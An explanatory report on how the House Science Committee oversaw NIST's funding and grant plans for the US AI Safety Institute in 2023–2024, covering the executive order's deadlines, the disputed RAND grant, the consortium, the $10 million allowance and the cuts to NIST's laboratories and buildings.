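# House Science Committee oversight of NIST's resources for the US AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024

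## NIST's AI assignment and who decides its budget

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards laboratory of the US Department of Commerce. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST a long list of artificial intelligence (AI) tasks, most of them due within a year. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced that NIST would also lead a new US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Neither the order nor the announcement provided funding. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee) writes the laws governing NIST but does not set its yearly funding. Over the next year, the committee questioned NIST about how it would pay for the work and which outside researchers it would support.

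### A small laboratory

Congress created NIST in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, because American industry lagged behind other countries in measurement. Its scientists keep the nation's time and units, investigate building failures, and write guidance on cybersecurity and other subjects. NIST is not a regulator, and companies mostly adopt its guidance by choice. According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), NIST had 3,400 employees in December 2024, plus about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral fellows. The 2023 numbers were probably similar. Some staff had worked for decades on forerunners of today's AI, including speech recognition in the 1990s and later bias in facial recognition.

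For fiscal year 2023, which ended a month before the order, Congress gave NIST $1,627.3 million, according to NIST's *President's FY 2024 Budget Request To Congress*. Almost a quarter of that, $394.8 million, went to community projects, or earmarks, which individual members of Congress choose. Most are at universities, and their money only passes through NIST's accounts. That left about $1.23 billion for NIST's own work. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), in *FY23 Budget Outcomes* (2023), put NIST's AI research budget for the previous year at about $34 million and noted that Congress had told the agency to add at least $4 million. That makes roughly $38 million, or 3 percent of the money for NIST's own work.

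The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in a February 2023 report that NIST was also struggling to attract specialists whom private companies could pay more. The Federation of American Scientists cited this finding in *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*.

### What the order asked for

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register. Biden gave NIST five assignments by name, with deadlines, usually by instructing the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST. He gave two more to the Secretary alone.

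| Task | Assigned to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Begin work with industry on specifications and best practices for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | NIST | 180 days (April 27, 2024) |
| Report on ways to authenticate, label and detect AI-generated content | Commerce | 240 days (June 26, 2024) |
| Guidelines for safe and secure AI, with new companions to NIST's existing frameworks on AI risk and secure software; an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities; guidelines for red-teaming; testing environments | NIST | 270 days (July 26, 2024) |
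| Plan for global engagement on AI standards | Commerce | 270 days (July 26, 2024) |
| Guidelines for judging differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what shared data can reveal about any one person | NIST | 365 days (October 29, 2024) |
| Help the State Department and the US Agency for International Development write a playbook on AI in global development | NIST | 365 days (October 29, 2024) |
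| Tools to help federal agencies follow minimum practices for managing AI risk | NIST | 90 days after the White House budget office issued its guidance on those practices |

In practice, the two Commerce tasks fell to NIST, which later listed reports on AI standards and on synthetic content among what it had delivered under the order (NIST, 2025).

The most demanding tasks were due 270 days after the order and required laboratory work as well as drafting. The order called for procedures that developers could use to red-team "dual-use foundation models", which means deliberately attacking them to find their flaws. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and, with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation,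 help make testing environments available.

Other parts of the order depended on this work, so a delay at NIST would have held up more than NIST's own publications. Companies building the most powerful models had to report their red-team results to the government, and those tests were supposed to follow NIST's guidance. Until the guidance existed, companies would report whatever tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a few other dangers. The Department of Homeland Security also had to work NIST's existing AI framework into its advice for operators of critical infrastructure.

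Section 13(b) makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". This clause is standard, but it mattered here because a president can redirect an agency's work by executive order, but only Congress can give it money. Biden did encourage agencies to submit AI proposals to the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' technology projects. Otherwise, NIST had to find the people and equipment within a budget that Congress had drawn up for other purposes.

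### An institute that the order does not mention

The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on November 1, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit. The Department of Commerce (2023) assigned the institute to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places for researchers to evaluate new risks. The next day, NIST (2023) invited outside organizations to join a consortium that would support the institute, and presented both the institute and the consortium as part of its response to President Biden's executive order on AI.

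The order does not name an AI Safety Institute. The closest name in it is the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security. Members of the House Science Committee nevertheless traced AISI to the order. In a December 2023 press release, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2023) wrote that AISI "was established in" the order. The mistake is understandable because the Commerce Department had announced the institute "at the direction of President Biden" and tied its purpose to the order's tasks.

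No statute created AISI, and no section of the executive order required it. The institute rested on a Commerce Department decision, and the department had no separate appropriation to run it, which made the institute less secure. But because it did not depend on the order, it was able to continue after President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (notes to Chapter 119 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code). It was renamed in June 2025.

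### Who decides NIST's budget

Money reaches NIST in three steps. The president sends Congress a budget request. The authorizing committees (in the House, the Science Committee) write laws that permit programs and suggest how much to spend on them. The appropriations committees then write the yearly spending bills, and only those bills provide money.

An authorization can specify exact amounts without providing any money. In a bill from the previous Congress, printed in a House report, the Science Committee proposed authorizing $1,409.07 million for NIST in fiscal year 2022, including $915.6 million for laboratories and $140 million for buildings. Congress appropriated $1,230.1 million for that year.

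The spending bills divide NIST's money among three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS, here the research account) pays for the laboratories, including their work on AI, cybersecurity and quantum science, and also paid for AISI. Construction of Research Facilities (CRF, the construction account) pays for building and repair. Industrial Technology Services supports manufacturers and is of little relevance here.

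Members of both parties measured NIST's funding against the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act appropriated about $50 billion for the semiconductor industry, much of it for NIST to administer. Apart from that money, the act is "primarily an authorization bill", as the Bipartisan Policy Center explains, and its programs still needed yearly appropriations. For NIST, it authorized an increase from $1.230 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $2.283 billion in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*.

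Congress exceeded this path in the first year, but only because of community projects. Hourihan (2023), in *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*, compared the authorized sums with the appropriations and found NIST $103 million over the target. The table below combines Hourihan's authorized figures with NIST's own count of its appropriation, excluding one-time supplemental funds.

| Fiscal year 2023, $ million | Authorized | Appropriated | Of which community projects | Left for NIST |
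|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research account | 979 | 953.0 | 62.5 | 890.5 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 372 | 212.0 | 0 | 212.0 |
| Construction account | 200 | 462.3 | 332.3 | 130.0 |
| Total | 1,551 | 1,627.3 | 394.8 | 1,232.5 |

NIST's construction account received more than twice what the act authorized, but 70 percent of the money went to other institutions, including $45 million for a computing facility at the University of Alabama. That left NIST with about a third less than the authorized sum for its own failing buildings. The laboratories received about 9 percent less than authorized. Hourihan, who counts $27 million in supplemental money, puts the shortfall for the whole agency at 19 percent.

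The act authorized $1.652 billion for fiscal year 2024, and the administration requested $1.632 billion. Axios reported in *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024) that the March 2024 spending package provided $1.46 billion, and community projects again took a share of the total. The cut, which FedScoop put at nearly 12 percent from the year before, came in the first full year of work under the order.

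It is not unusual for NIST to receive less money than Congress has authorized. Congress had earlier set out to double some of the agency's accounts, but the Congressional Research Service found that they grew by 42 percent over the ten years from 2006. A shortfall against the CHIPS and Science Act is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers singled out AI, or NIST, for neglect. It does mean that the agency had little slack when the order arrived.

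### The committee and its members

At a May 2023 hearing on NIST's budget, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, said that "although we don't do the appropriations", the committee needed to advocate for money for the agency's buildings. The committee published the transcript as *An Overview of the Budget Proposal for the National Institute of Standards* (2024).

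The committee can write to NIST to request documents or a briefing. It can call NIST's director to a hearing and afterwards send questions for the record, which the director answers in writing. It can also write bills, and in September 2024 it approved one to give an AI center at NIST a basis in law. It cannot appropriate money for NIST, so members who wanted $10 million for AISI in early 2024 had to request it by letter from the House Appropriations Committee.

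Six members did most of the work described here. Republicans held the House majority in 2023 and 2024, so a Republican chaired the committee and each subcommittee, and a Democrat led the minority on each as "ranking member".

- **Full committee:** Frank Lucas of Oklahoma (chairman) and Zoe Lofgren of California.
- **Research and Technology Subcommittee:** Mike Collins of Georgia (chairman) and Haley Stevens of Michigan.
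- **Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee:** Jay Obernolte of California (chairman) and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina.

None of them started out as an opponent of NIST. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, enacted on January 1, 2021, required NIST to produce the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines that help organizations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. At the May 2023 hearing, Lucas called the act "a bill by this Committee" and praised NIST's open process for developing the framework. He had also defended the framework in January 2023, when he and James Comer, the chairman of the House oversight committee, complained in a letter that the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was inconsistent with it. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, told him that the two documents were compatible and that NIST had published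 a comparison.

Along with her praise, Lofgren noted in her written statement that NIST had produced the framework "with limited resources and only a handful of staff". She also worried that AI was moving so fast that voluntary guidelines might be "too little too late". She raised her concern about NIST's capacity almost six months before Biden gave the agency more work.

At the same hearing, Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, noted that the administration's request for fiscal year 2024 included $20 million more for cybersecurity but only $5 million more for AI, and asked what message that sent. Locascio replied that the agency would focus its AI resources "very, very tightly", with the framework as the first priority. In *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, Locascio testified that the administration's next budget request, made after the order and the founding of AISI, included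 $50 million to carry out both.

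## The December 2023 letter on grants and outside partners

On December 14, 2023, six weeks after the Commerce Department announced AISI, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the institute's plans to pay outside organizations for research. Three were Republicans (Lucas, Collins and Obernolte) and three Democrats (Lofgren, Stevens and Foushee). They praised NIST's work on trustworthy AI but objected that it had planned awards without announcing a competition and that much AI safety research fell short of ordinary scientific standards. They asked for a briefing on how the institute would award and use its funds.

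NIST could have met the objection about procedure by publishing a notice and holding an open competition. The objection about science was harder to meet because it applied to almost anyone NIST might have chosen.

### Grants without an announced competition

An agency that wants to pay for outside research normally publishes a notice of funding opportunity, which sets out the subject, the money available and how reviewers will judge applications. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for Lucas, said NIST told committee staff on November 2, 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, that it intended to make AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition, public posting or funding notice (Politico, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, 2023).

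On the same day, NIST invited any interested organization to join its new consortium. The agency held a public listening session about the institute on November 17 and briefed congressional staff on December 11, but by Vaughan's account it did not mention the two grants on either occasion. The members grew more concerned each time and sent their letter three days after the December briefing.

A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". This is consistent with Vaughan's account, because NIST may have planned two direct awards in early November and reconsidered by mid-December, which would also explain why it did not mention them. But the details of the November plan come only from Vaughan. Since AISI had no appropriation of its own, any grants would have used money that Congress had given NIST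 for other work, which gave the committee another reason to ask who would receive it.

Jennifer Huergo, a NIST spokesperson, confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to AIPressRoom's repost of a WIRED story, *America's Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch*. It is unclear whether the members ever got their briefing.

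### The quality of AI safety research

In the passages that Rep. Valerie Foushee's office released, the members called findings in the field "often self-referential" and wrote that they lacked the quality that comes from answering experts' criticism. Researchers also disagreed about the field's scope, taxonomies and definitions. The members also accused outside groups of routinely hiding "behind secrecy" and failing to give evidence for their claims.

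Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* lists some of the results the members wanted to avoid: research that does little to reduce risk, work that companies keep secret, and evaluation methods that lack validity. A test is valid if it measures what its designers want to measure. For example, a chatbot's high score on a virology exam is evidence that it knows a lot of virology, but much weaker evidence that it could help someone make a weapon.

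In a footnote, the members cited a RAND Corporation study as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. The think tank was investigating whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help people carry out a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by RAND's Christopher Mouton and colleagues, presented preliminary findings that AI could produce concerning text, but left its practical effect on an attack to future research.

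RAND published its final results in January 2024. According to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, RAND recruited 15 teams of three to play the attackers and gave each team one of four harmful goals to plan for. Every team could use the internet, and for each goal two teams also had a chatbot, a different one in each case. RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. Walsh thought RAND might have overstated its results when it announced that the models did not increase the risk, because it had tested only whether they helped people write a plan.

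The RAND study therefore supports only part of the members' complaint. The report they cited had not gone through academic peer review, and Walsh raised the kind of objection a good reviewer would. But the study is a poor example of researchers making alarming claims without evidence. The RAND team called its first findings preliminary, and its final result was reassuring, which would be surprising if the team were determined to exaggerate the danger. That result applies only to the models of 2023, which are now several generations old, so it is no reason for reassurance about current ones.

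The members made a stronger argument about time. They wrote that developing good tests of trustworthiness for successive language models "could itself take years", and that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right". But Locascio could not extend the 270-day deadline that Biden had set for the guidelines and benchmarks. If the members were right, NIST could meet the deadline only by publishing guidance before the science was ready or by labeling its early guidance provisional.

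The weakness of the science can also be a reason for NIST to do more. NIST asked for public comments on its tasks under the order, and the research institute Data & Society replied in February 2024. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) agreed with the members that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity, and concluded that NIST had the important task of building consensus on sound ones. That seems right, since a field whose researchers cannot agree on definitions needs a measurement laboratory. But this argument supports slow, careful research, which is what the members wanted NIST to fund.

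### The planned partnership with RAND

The members did not name the two groups that NIST planned to fund. Politico identified one of them as RAND, citing an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company, both unnamed. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny it, and Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment. NIST would not say whether its staff had told the committee on November 2 about a partnership with RAND. RAND did not respond to Politico's questions about a partnership.

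Both sources said the committee was concerned about RAND's funding and its growing focus on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Some of RAND's money came from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists consider AI and engineered diseases some of the world's most serious dangers. Politico counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, among them.

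Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances, is a major funder of the movement's causes. It gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Most of the money was a $10.5 million gift for Matheny to spend at his discretion, according to Open Philanthropy. Matheny divided it among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security.

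Critics in the AI and biosecurity fields told Politico that effective altruists put too much weight on catastrophic risks for which there was little evidence. They also suspected that the movement's ties to leading AI companies served to hold back competitors, or to distract regulators from harms AI was already causing. The policy professional complained that people who study existential risk had no benchmarks and did not meet the standards of measurement science.

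Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later raised RAND's connections in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He put Open Philanthropy's support at $16 million. Citing a September 2023 announcement, he also listed Matheny as one of the five members of a trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic. The letter is partisan, and much of it concerns alleged censorship of social media. It also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy, which is funded by Moskovitz's fortune, the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Cruz did not ask about the partnership with NIST.

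RAND's link to the executive order bears more directly on the grants. Politico reported that senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to the order, while RAND's spokesperson, according to Cruz, described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Even on RAND's account, it had advised the White House on NIST's new tasks, and if Politico's sources were right, it was now in line for a grant to help carry them out. That made an award without competition hard to defend, whatever one thinks of effective altruism, though it does not show that RAND's research was poor or that Open Philanthropy influenced NIST.

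### Carnegie Mellon's grant

NIST needed outside help because it had a small AI budget, could not match private salaries, and had most of its new tasks due within a year. A grant pays a university or think tank to do research with its own staff, which lets an agency use experts it cannot hire. But every dollar NIST granted left less for its own laboratories.

On September 24, 2024, nine months after the letter, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million, equal to about a sixth of NIST's AI research budget for fiscal year 2023, for a research center on testing and evaluating AI. The center's researchers planned to develop metrics, tools and evaluation procedures and test them in fields such as finance, education and energy. The university said they would support NIST's AI Innovation Lab, which is separate from the AISI, so the award was not simply a delayed version of the AISI grants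 that had worried the committee.

The choice partly addressed the members' scientific objection, since the center's purpose was to improve the measurement of AI. It is less clear whether NIST addressed their objection about procedure. The money came through NIST's existing Measurement Science and Engineering Research Grant Program, but Carnegie Mellon's announcement does not mention a competition or other applicants. NIST had also already worked with another of the university's centers on putting the AI Risk Management Framework into practice.

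### The consortium

NIST could also get help without paying for it. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), an outside organization contributes staff, tools, data or money to joint work with a federal laboratory. The laboratory can contribute its own staff, equipment and facilities, but by law it cannot pay its partners. This suited NIST, which had new tasks and no new money. In its November 2 notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST wrote that it wanted to use the members' "additional resources and capabilities" to meet the requirements of the executive order.

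NIST expected members to contribute technical expertise, along with models, data or products, support for the consortium's infrastructure, and space for researchers and workshops. The notice did not mention a membership fee. The consortium's tasks closely matched NIST's own under the order, so NIST was seeking outside help with both its routine assignments and its hardest ones, including the work on harmful capabilities and red-teaming.

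NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by January 15, 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). On February 8, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium, which NIST said had more than 200 members. The first membership list (NIST, 2024) includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It also includes small groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research, as well as privacy advocates, banks, the tractor maker Deere and the New York Public Library. Carnegie Mellon and RAND both joined. RAND was now working with NIST openly and under the same kind of agreement as other members, whatever happened to the planned grant.

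NIST had advertised the consortium publicly, as the committee members wanted it to do with grants. But it promised to accept organizations that submitted complete letters of interest "on a first-come, first-served basis" rather than select them by scientific merit. This was reasonable for a forum in which no federal money changed hands, but it meant membership was not evidence of the quality of an organization's research.

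The consortium outlasted both the executive order and the institute's original name. By NIST's count, the original consortium included more than 280 organizations. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, gave it a new focus on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI, and called for more members. NIST also restarted its working group on chemical and biological security. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests they had slowed or stopped.

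NIST had promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Under the 2026 agreement, members may describe their participation publicly only in a short statement that NIST wrote, and they must send any opinion article to NIST for clearance. The statement disclaims any endorsement, so NIST may want to stop companies from advertising its approval. But the rules also make it harder for members to criticize the consortium in public.

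### Reliance on the companies under test

The companies whose models NIST had to learn to test were now supplying expertise for the tests. They understand those models better than anyone, but they also gain from tests that are easy to pass and guidelines that match what they already do. These interests can affect the result even if everyone acts in good faith, because when an agency has few specialists and the companies have many, the companies' experts tend to propose more of the methods and correct more of the drafts.

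In its call for consortium members, NIST wrote that it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders" to carry out the order. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at the agency, argued that AI was developing so quickly that NIST needed a highly interactive institute, and that the consortium would help safety methods keep up. More basically, NIST needed companies to cooperate because it could not make them hand over unreleased models.

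On August 29, 2024, AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, both already members of the consortium. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes two memorandums of understanding, which set up a framework for the institute to get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) quotes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the chance to have the institute "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". The institute could now look for problems before a model's release, but it had no power to stop the release.

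Some critics thought it was a mistake for NIST to test particular models. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, argued that people with a stake in the results would try to influence them, and that NIST could lose its reputation for neutrality. McBride cited a VentureBeat report, based on anonymous sources, that NIST staff had threatened to resign in March 2024 over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher with links to effective altruism, to lead AI safety at the institute. McBride still thought NIST was probably a good home for AISI, and wanted the agency to concentrate on methods and standards.

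The two kinds of work are hard to separate completely. Researchers who design a test for advanced models need to try it on advanced models, and in 2024 a few companies controlled most of those. A larger budget would have helped NIST hire its own experts and pay for independent research, and three of the letter's signers later requested $10 million for the institute. But NIST would still have needed a company's permission to test a model before its release.

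## The 2024 budget: up to $10 million for the institute, less for labs and buildings

In March 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on AISI but gave the agency no extra money for it, so NIST had to pay for the institute by doing less of its other work. The same spending act cut funding for NIST's laboratories by about 4 percent and for its own buildings by about a third.

### The requests

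On January 5, 2024, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell wrote to Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, who led the appropriations subcommittee that handles NIST's budget. They asked for $10 million to establish AISI in fiscal year 2024, which had begun the previous October. They understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and in evaluating what models can do, help form a joint research center on evaluation methods, and support the consortium. The letter does not divide the $10 million among these uses or explain why the institute needed that amount (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2024).

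Stevens and Obernolte led a companion letter to the House Appropriations Committee on February 22. Lofgren also signed it, as did Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republicans James Baird of Indiana and Tom Kean of New Jersey. *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024) lists the same three uses for the money. The passage it quotes on collaboration and public education matches the senators' letter word for word. The two letters were part of one campaign, so the second is not independent evidence of what the institute needed.

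The House members asked for an "additional" $10 million, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) described the senators' request similarly. But both requests came late. Congressional leaders reached a deal on government funding two days after the senators wrote, and the House letter came only 12 days before the final agreement appeared in the Congressional Record.

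### What Congress approved

Appropriators attach an explanatory statement to a spending act to tell agencies how Congress intends them to use the money. The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024) has one sentence on the institute: "Within the funds provided, up to $10,000,000 is available" for its establishment. "Within the funds provided" means that the money had to come out of what NIST was already getting. "Up to" made $10 million a maximum, so on a literal reading NIST could have complied without spending anything on the institute.

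The sentence before it helped AI more by requiring NIST to spend at least as much on AI as in fiscal year 2023, while most of its other research programs could receive at most their 2023 amounts. This protected AI from the coming cut and shifted it onto other work. But the protected sum had to cover both NIST's existing AI research and its new tasks under Biden's order, so NIST might have to do more AI work with the same funding.

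In June 2024, *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) described the $10 million as a "reprogramming of NIST base STRS funding", meaning that NIST moved money within its research account. Szakal, the acting head of the office that coordinates NIST's programs, included the sum in the $857 million left for the laboratories.

Public statements about the funding, read on their own, suggested that NIST had gained $10 million. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* that he had "fought for this funding" and called it a strong down payment. He kept the words "up to" but did not mention that NIST would have to take the money from its other research. The four senators left out even "up to", praising "$10 million in initial funding" in the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial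 Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). By April, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) was writing that the act had "included $10 million" for AISI.

The approval still had some value because NIST could now cite a written decision by Congress allowing it to spend research money on an institute that no statute had authorized. NIST did not use the whole allowance at first. In May 2024, Locascio told the House Science Committee that the agency was spending $6 million on the institute, according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024).

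### The 10 percent cut

NIST's total appropriation fell about 10 percent, from $1,627.3 million to $1,460.0 million. Lofgren called this cut "devastating", according to Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding* (2024). The total includes community projects, though, which changed more than anything else in the budget. The table uses Szakal's figures.

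| $ million | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's laboratories (research account) | 890.5 | 857.2 | −33.3 (−4%) |
| NIST's buildings (construction account) | 130.0 | 87.8 | −42.2 (−32%) |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| **NIST's own work** | **1,232.5** | **1,157.0** | **−75.5 (−6%)** |
| Community projects, research account | 62.5 | 222.8 | +160.3 |
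| Community projects, construction account | 332.3 | 80.2 | −252.1 |
| **Total** | **1,627.3** | **1,460.0** | **−167.3 (−10%)** |

Community projects accounted for more than half of the $167.3 million fall. NIST's own work lost 6 percent. (Some reports put the total cut at nearly 12 percent, probably because they counted $27 million in one-time supplemental money in 2023.)

The 10 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of the change in NIST's research funding, and Lofgren was wrong to describe it in a written question to Locascio as a cut to "NIST programs". It also understates the cut to buildings. The research account is misleading in the other direction. It grew by 13 percent, from $953 million to $1,080 million, because funding for the community projects in it more than tripled, even though funding for the laboratories fell.

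The 4 percent cut to NIST's laboratory funding does not account for inflation. If NIST had spent the full $10 million on AISI, the rest of its laboratory work would have had $847.2 million, 5 percent less than the year before.

### How NIST absorbed the research cut

Congress passed the budget more than five months into the fiscal year. In written answers to the committee, Locascio said that by then NIST could find savings only in uncommitted money for grants, contracts and travel, not in salaries. Congress had also told NIST to protect certain subjects, so only a limited number of programs could be cut.

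Grants and similar awards lost $12.3 million, more than a third of the $33 million. Most of this was money NIST had planned to award but had not yet promised. The exception was the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, a group of universities led by Iowa State that works on the reliability of evidence used in court. NIST had funded it for nine years and dropped the tenth and final year, worth $3.8 million. Locascio wrote that the decision was "solely due to budgetary reductions" and had nothing to do with the center's performance.

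This is hard to reconcile with Szakal's slides, which list forensic science among 16 areas that NIST would keep at 2023 funding levels. NIST may have maintained funding for its own forensic research while cutting the outside center, in which case level funding for the area did not protect everyone working in it.

NIST also froze hiring, cut the number of students and postdoctoral researchers, and scaled back some programs, according to Taylor's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024). Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) also reported that the agency had let students and postdocs go. The permanent staff kept their jobs. Locascio told the committee that NIST had paused work including new standards for electric vehicles and new capacity for clinical and biological standards. Congress had encouraged the agency to do more in AI, quantum science,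 biotechnology and communications, but Locascio told Stevens that NIST could not increase its investment in such technologies after the cut.

#### The vulnerability database

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of known software security flaws that companies and governments use to decide what to fix. In February 2024, NIST cut back the analysis it adds to each new entry, and a backlog of thousands of flaws built up. Lofgren blamed the temporary spending measures Congress passed while it argued over the full budget. The backlog began before the 2024 act, so the act's budget cut did not cause it.

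The cut made the database harder to fix. Once NIST had its budget, it used the reduced research account to hire a contractor and make up to $8.5 million a year available for the database. To free up that money, it scaled back its work on standards and testing for federal employee and military identity cards, limited grants to universities, and sent fewer people to meetings where standards are written.

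The database and the institute could together take up to $18.5 million from the same research budget, which had already lost $33 million. Both were reasonable priorities, but the database was an existing service whose users noticed at once when it fell behind.

### The state of the buildings

NIST has two main campuses, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, and most of their buildings date from the 1950s and 1960s. Congress ordered an outside study of these facilities in the budget for fiscal year 2021, and the National Academies published it as *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023). For the study, a committee of a dozen experts toured both campuses, questioned staff, and reviewed NIST's plans and cost estimates.

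The committee found that 63 percent of NIST's research facilities and 69 percent of its other facilities were below the Commerce Department's standard. The department scores a building by dividing its repair cost by its replacement cost and subtracting the result from one. Research buildings must score at least 90 percent and most others at least 80 percent. A laboratory that needs $15 million in repairs and would cost $100 million to replace scores 85 percent, so it would fail.

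A building with a failing score is not necessarily close to collapse. But some serious problems don't affect the score, because it is based on a building's original design. A laboratory from 1962 could be in perfect repair and still lack the control over temperature, humidity and vibration that precise measurement now requires.

The examples of damage are easier to picture:

- A flood in 2018 damaged the underground chamber of NIST's Kibble balance, an instrument that helped redefine the kilogram. Repairs took until March 2023, according to Physics Today's *Urgent measures are needed to shore up NIST's crumbling facilities* (2023).
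- Power outages destroyed a $6 million electron microscope, and water leaks destroyed another worth $2.5 million.
- Dry winter air in Boulder kept ruining radiation sensors meant for national security work. After three months of failures, the staff solved the problem with home humidifiers.
- Hot-water pipes in the Gaithersburg headquarters failed 13 times in 11 months. In February 2023, Locascio said that she had not used her office since November because the building was "basically shut down", as Thomas (2023), in *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities*, reported.

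Researchers told the committee that such problems reduced their productivity by 10 to 40 percent, typically 20 percent. These estimates may be too high, because they came from people who wanted better laboratories, in a study that NIST paid for. Skip Vaughn, NIST's chief facilities officer, put the loss at $138 million of research a year. Even if the true figure is half that, NIST was losing about twice as much research each year to bad buildings as to the 2024 cut.

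A second expert panel reached a similar conclusion about the Boulder physics laboratories in January 2024. The labs still did world-class research but needed hundreds of millions of dollars in repairs and modernization (Taylor 2024, *Decaying Facilities Threaten NIST's Physics Labs, Panel Finds*). The first committee had warned that good results from bad buildings were "an illusion that will soon collapse". The Washington Post reported on the buildings in March 2024, the same month Congress cut the money for them.

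### What was left for repairs

The National Academies committee blamed the decay of NIST's facilities on two decades of low funding. It looked for mismanagement by the facilities office and found none. The committee endorsed a plan to spend $300 million to $400 million a year for 12 years on construction and major renovation. NIST would need another $120 million to $150 million a year just to stop the decay from getting worse, bringing the total to at least $420 million a year.

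For 2024, Congress gave NIST $87.8 million for maintenance and major repairs and nothing for major construction on its own campuses. Szakal listed $54.6 million of this as recurring annual costs, which left $33.2 million for everything else, including safety projects, underground pipes and leaking roofs. NIST's backlog of deferred maintenance (overdue repairs) was more than $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2023, and the $33.2 million would have covered about 3 percent of it.

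In the explanatory statement, appropriators noted that NIST still had $57.4 million in unspent maintenance money from earlier years and told the agency to give priority to the backlog. That brought the total available to $145.2 million, so the one-third cut exaggerates how much less NIST could spend on repairs in 2024. The unspent money may also explain why appropriators thought the cut was tolerable. But NIST could spend it only once, and even if all of it had gone to the backlog, it and the $33.2 million would have covered about 8 percent.

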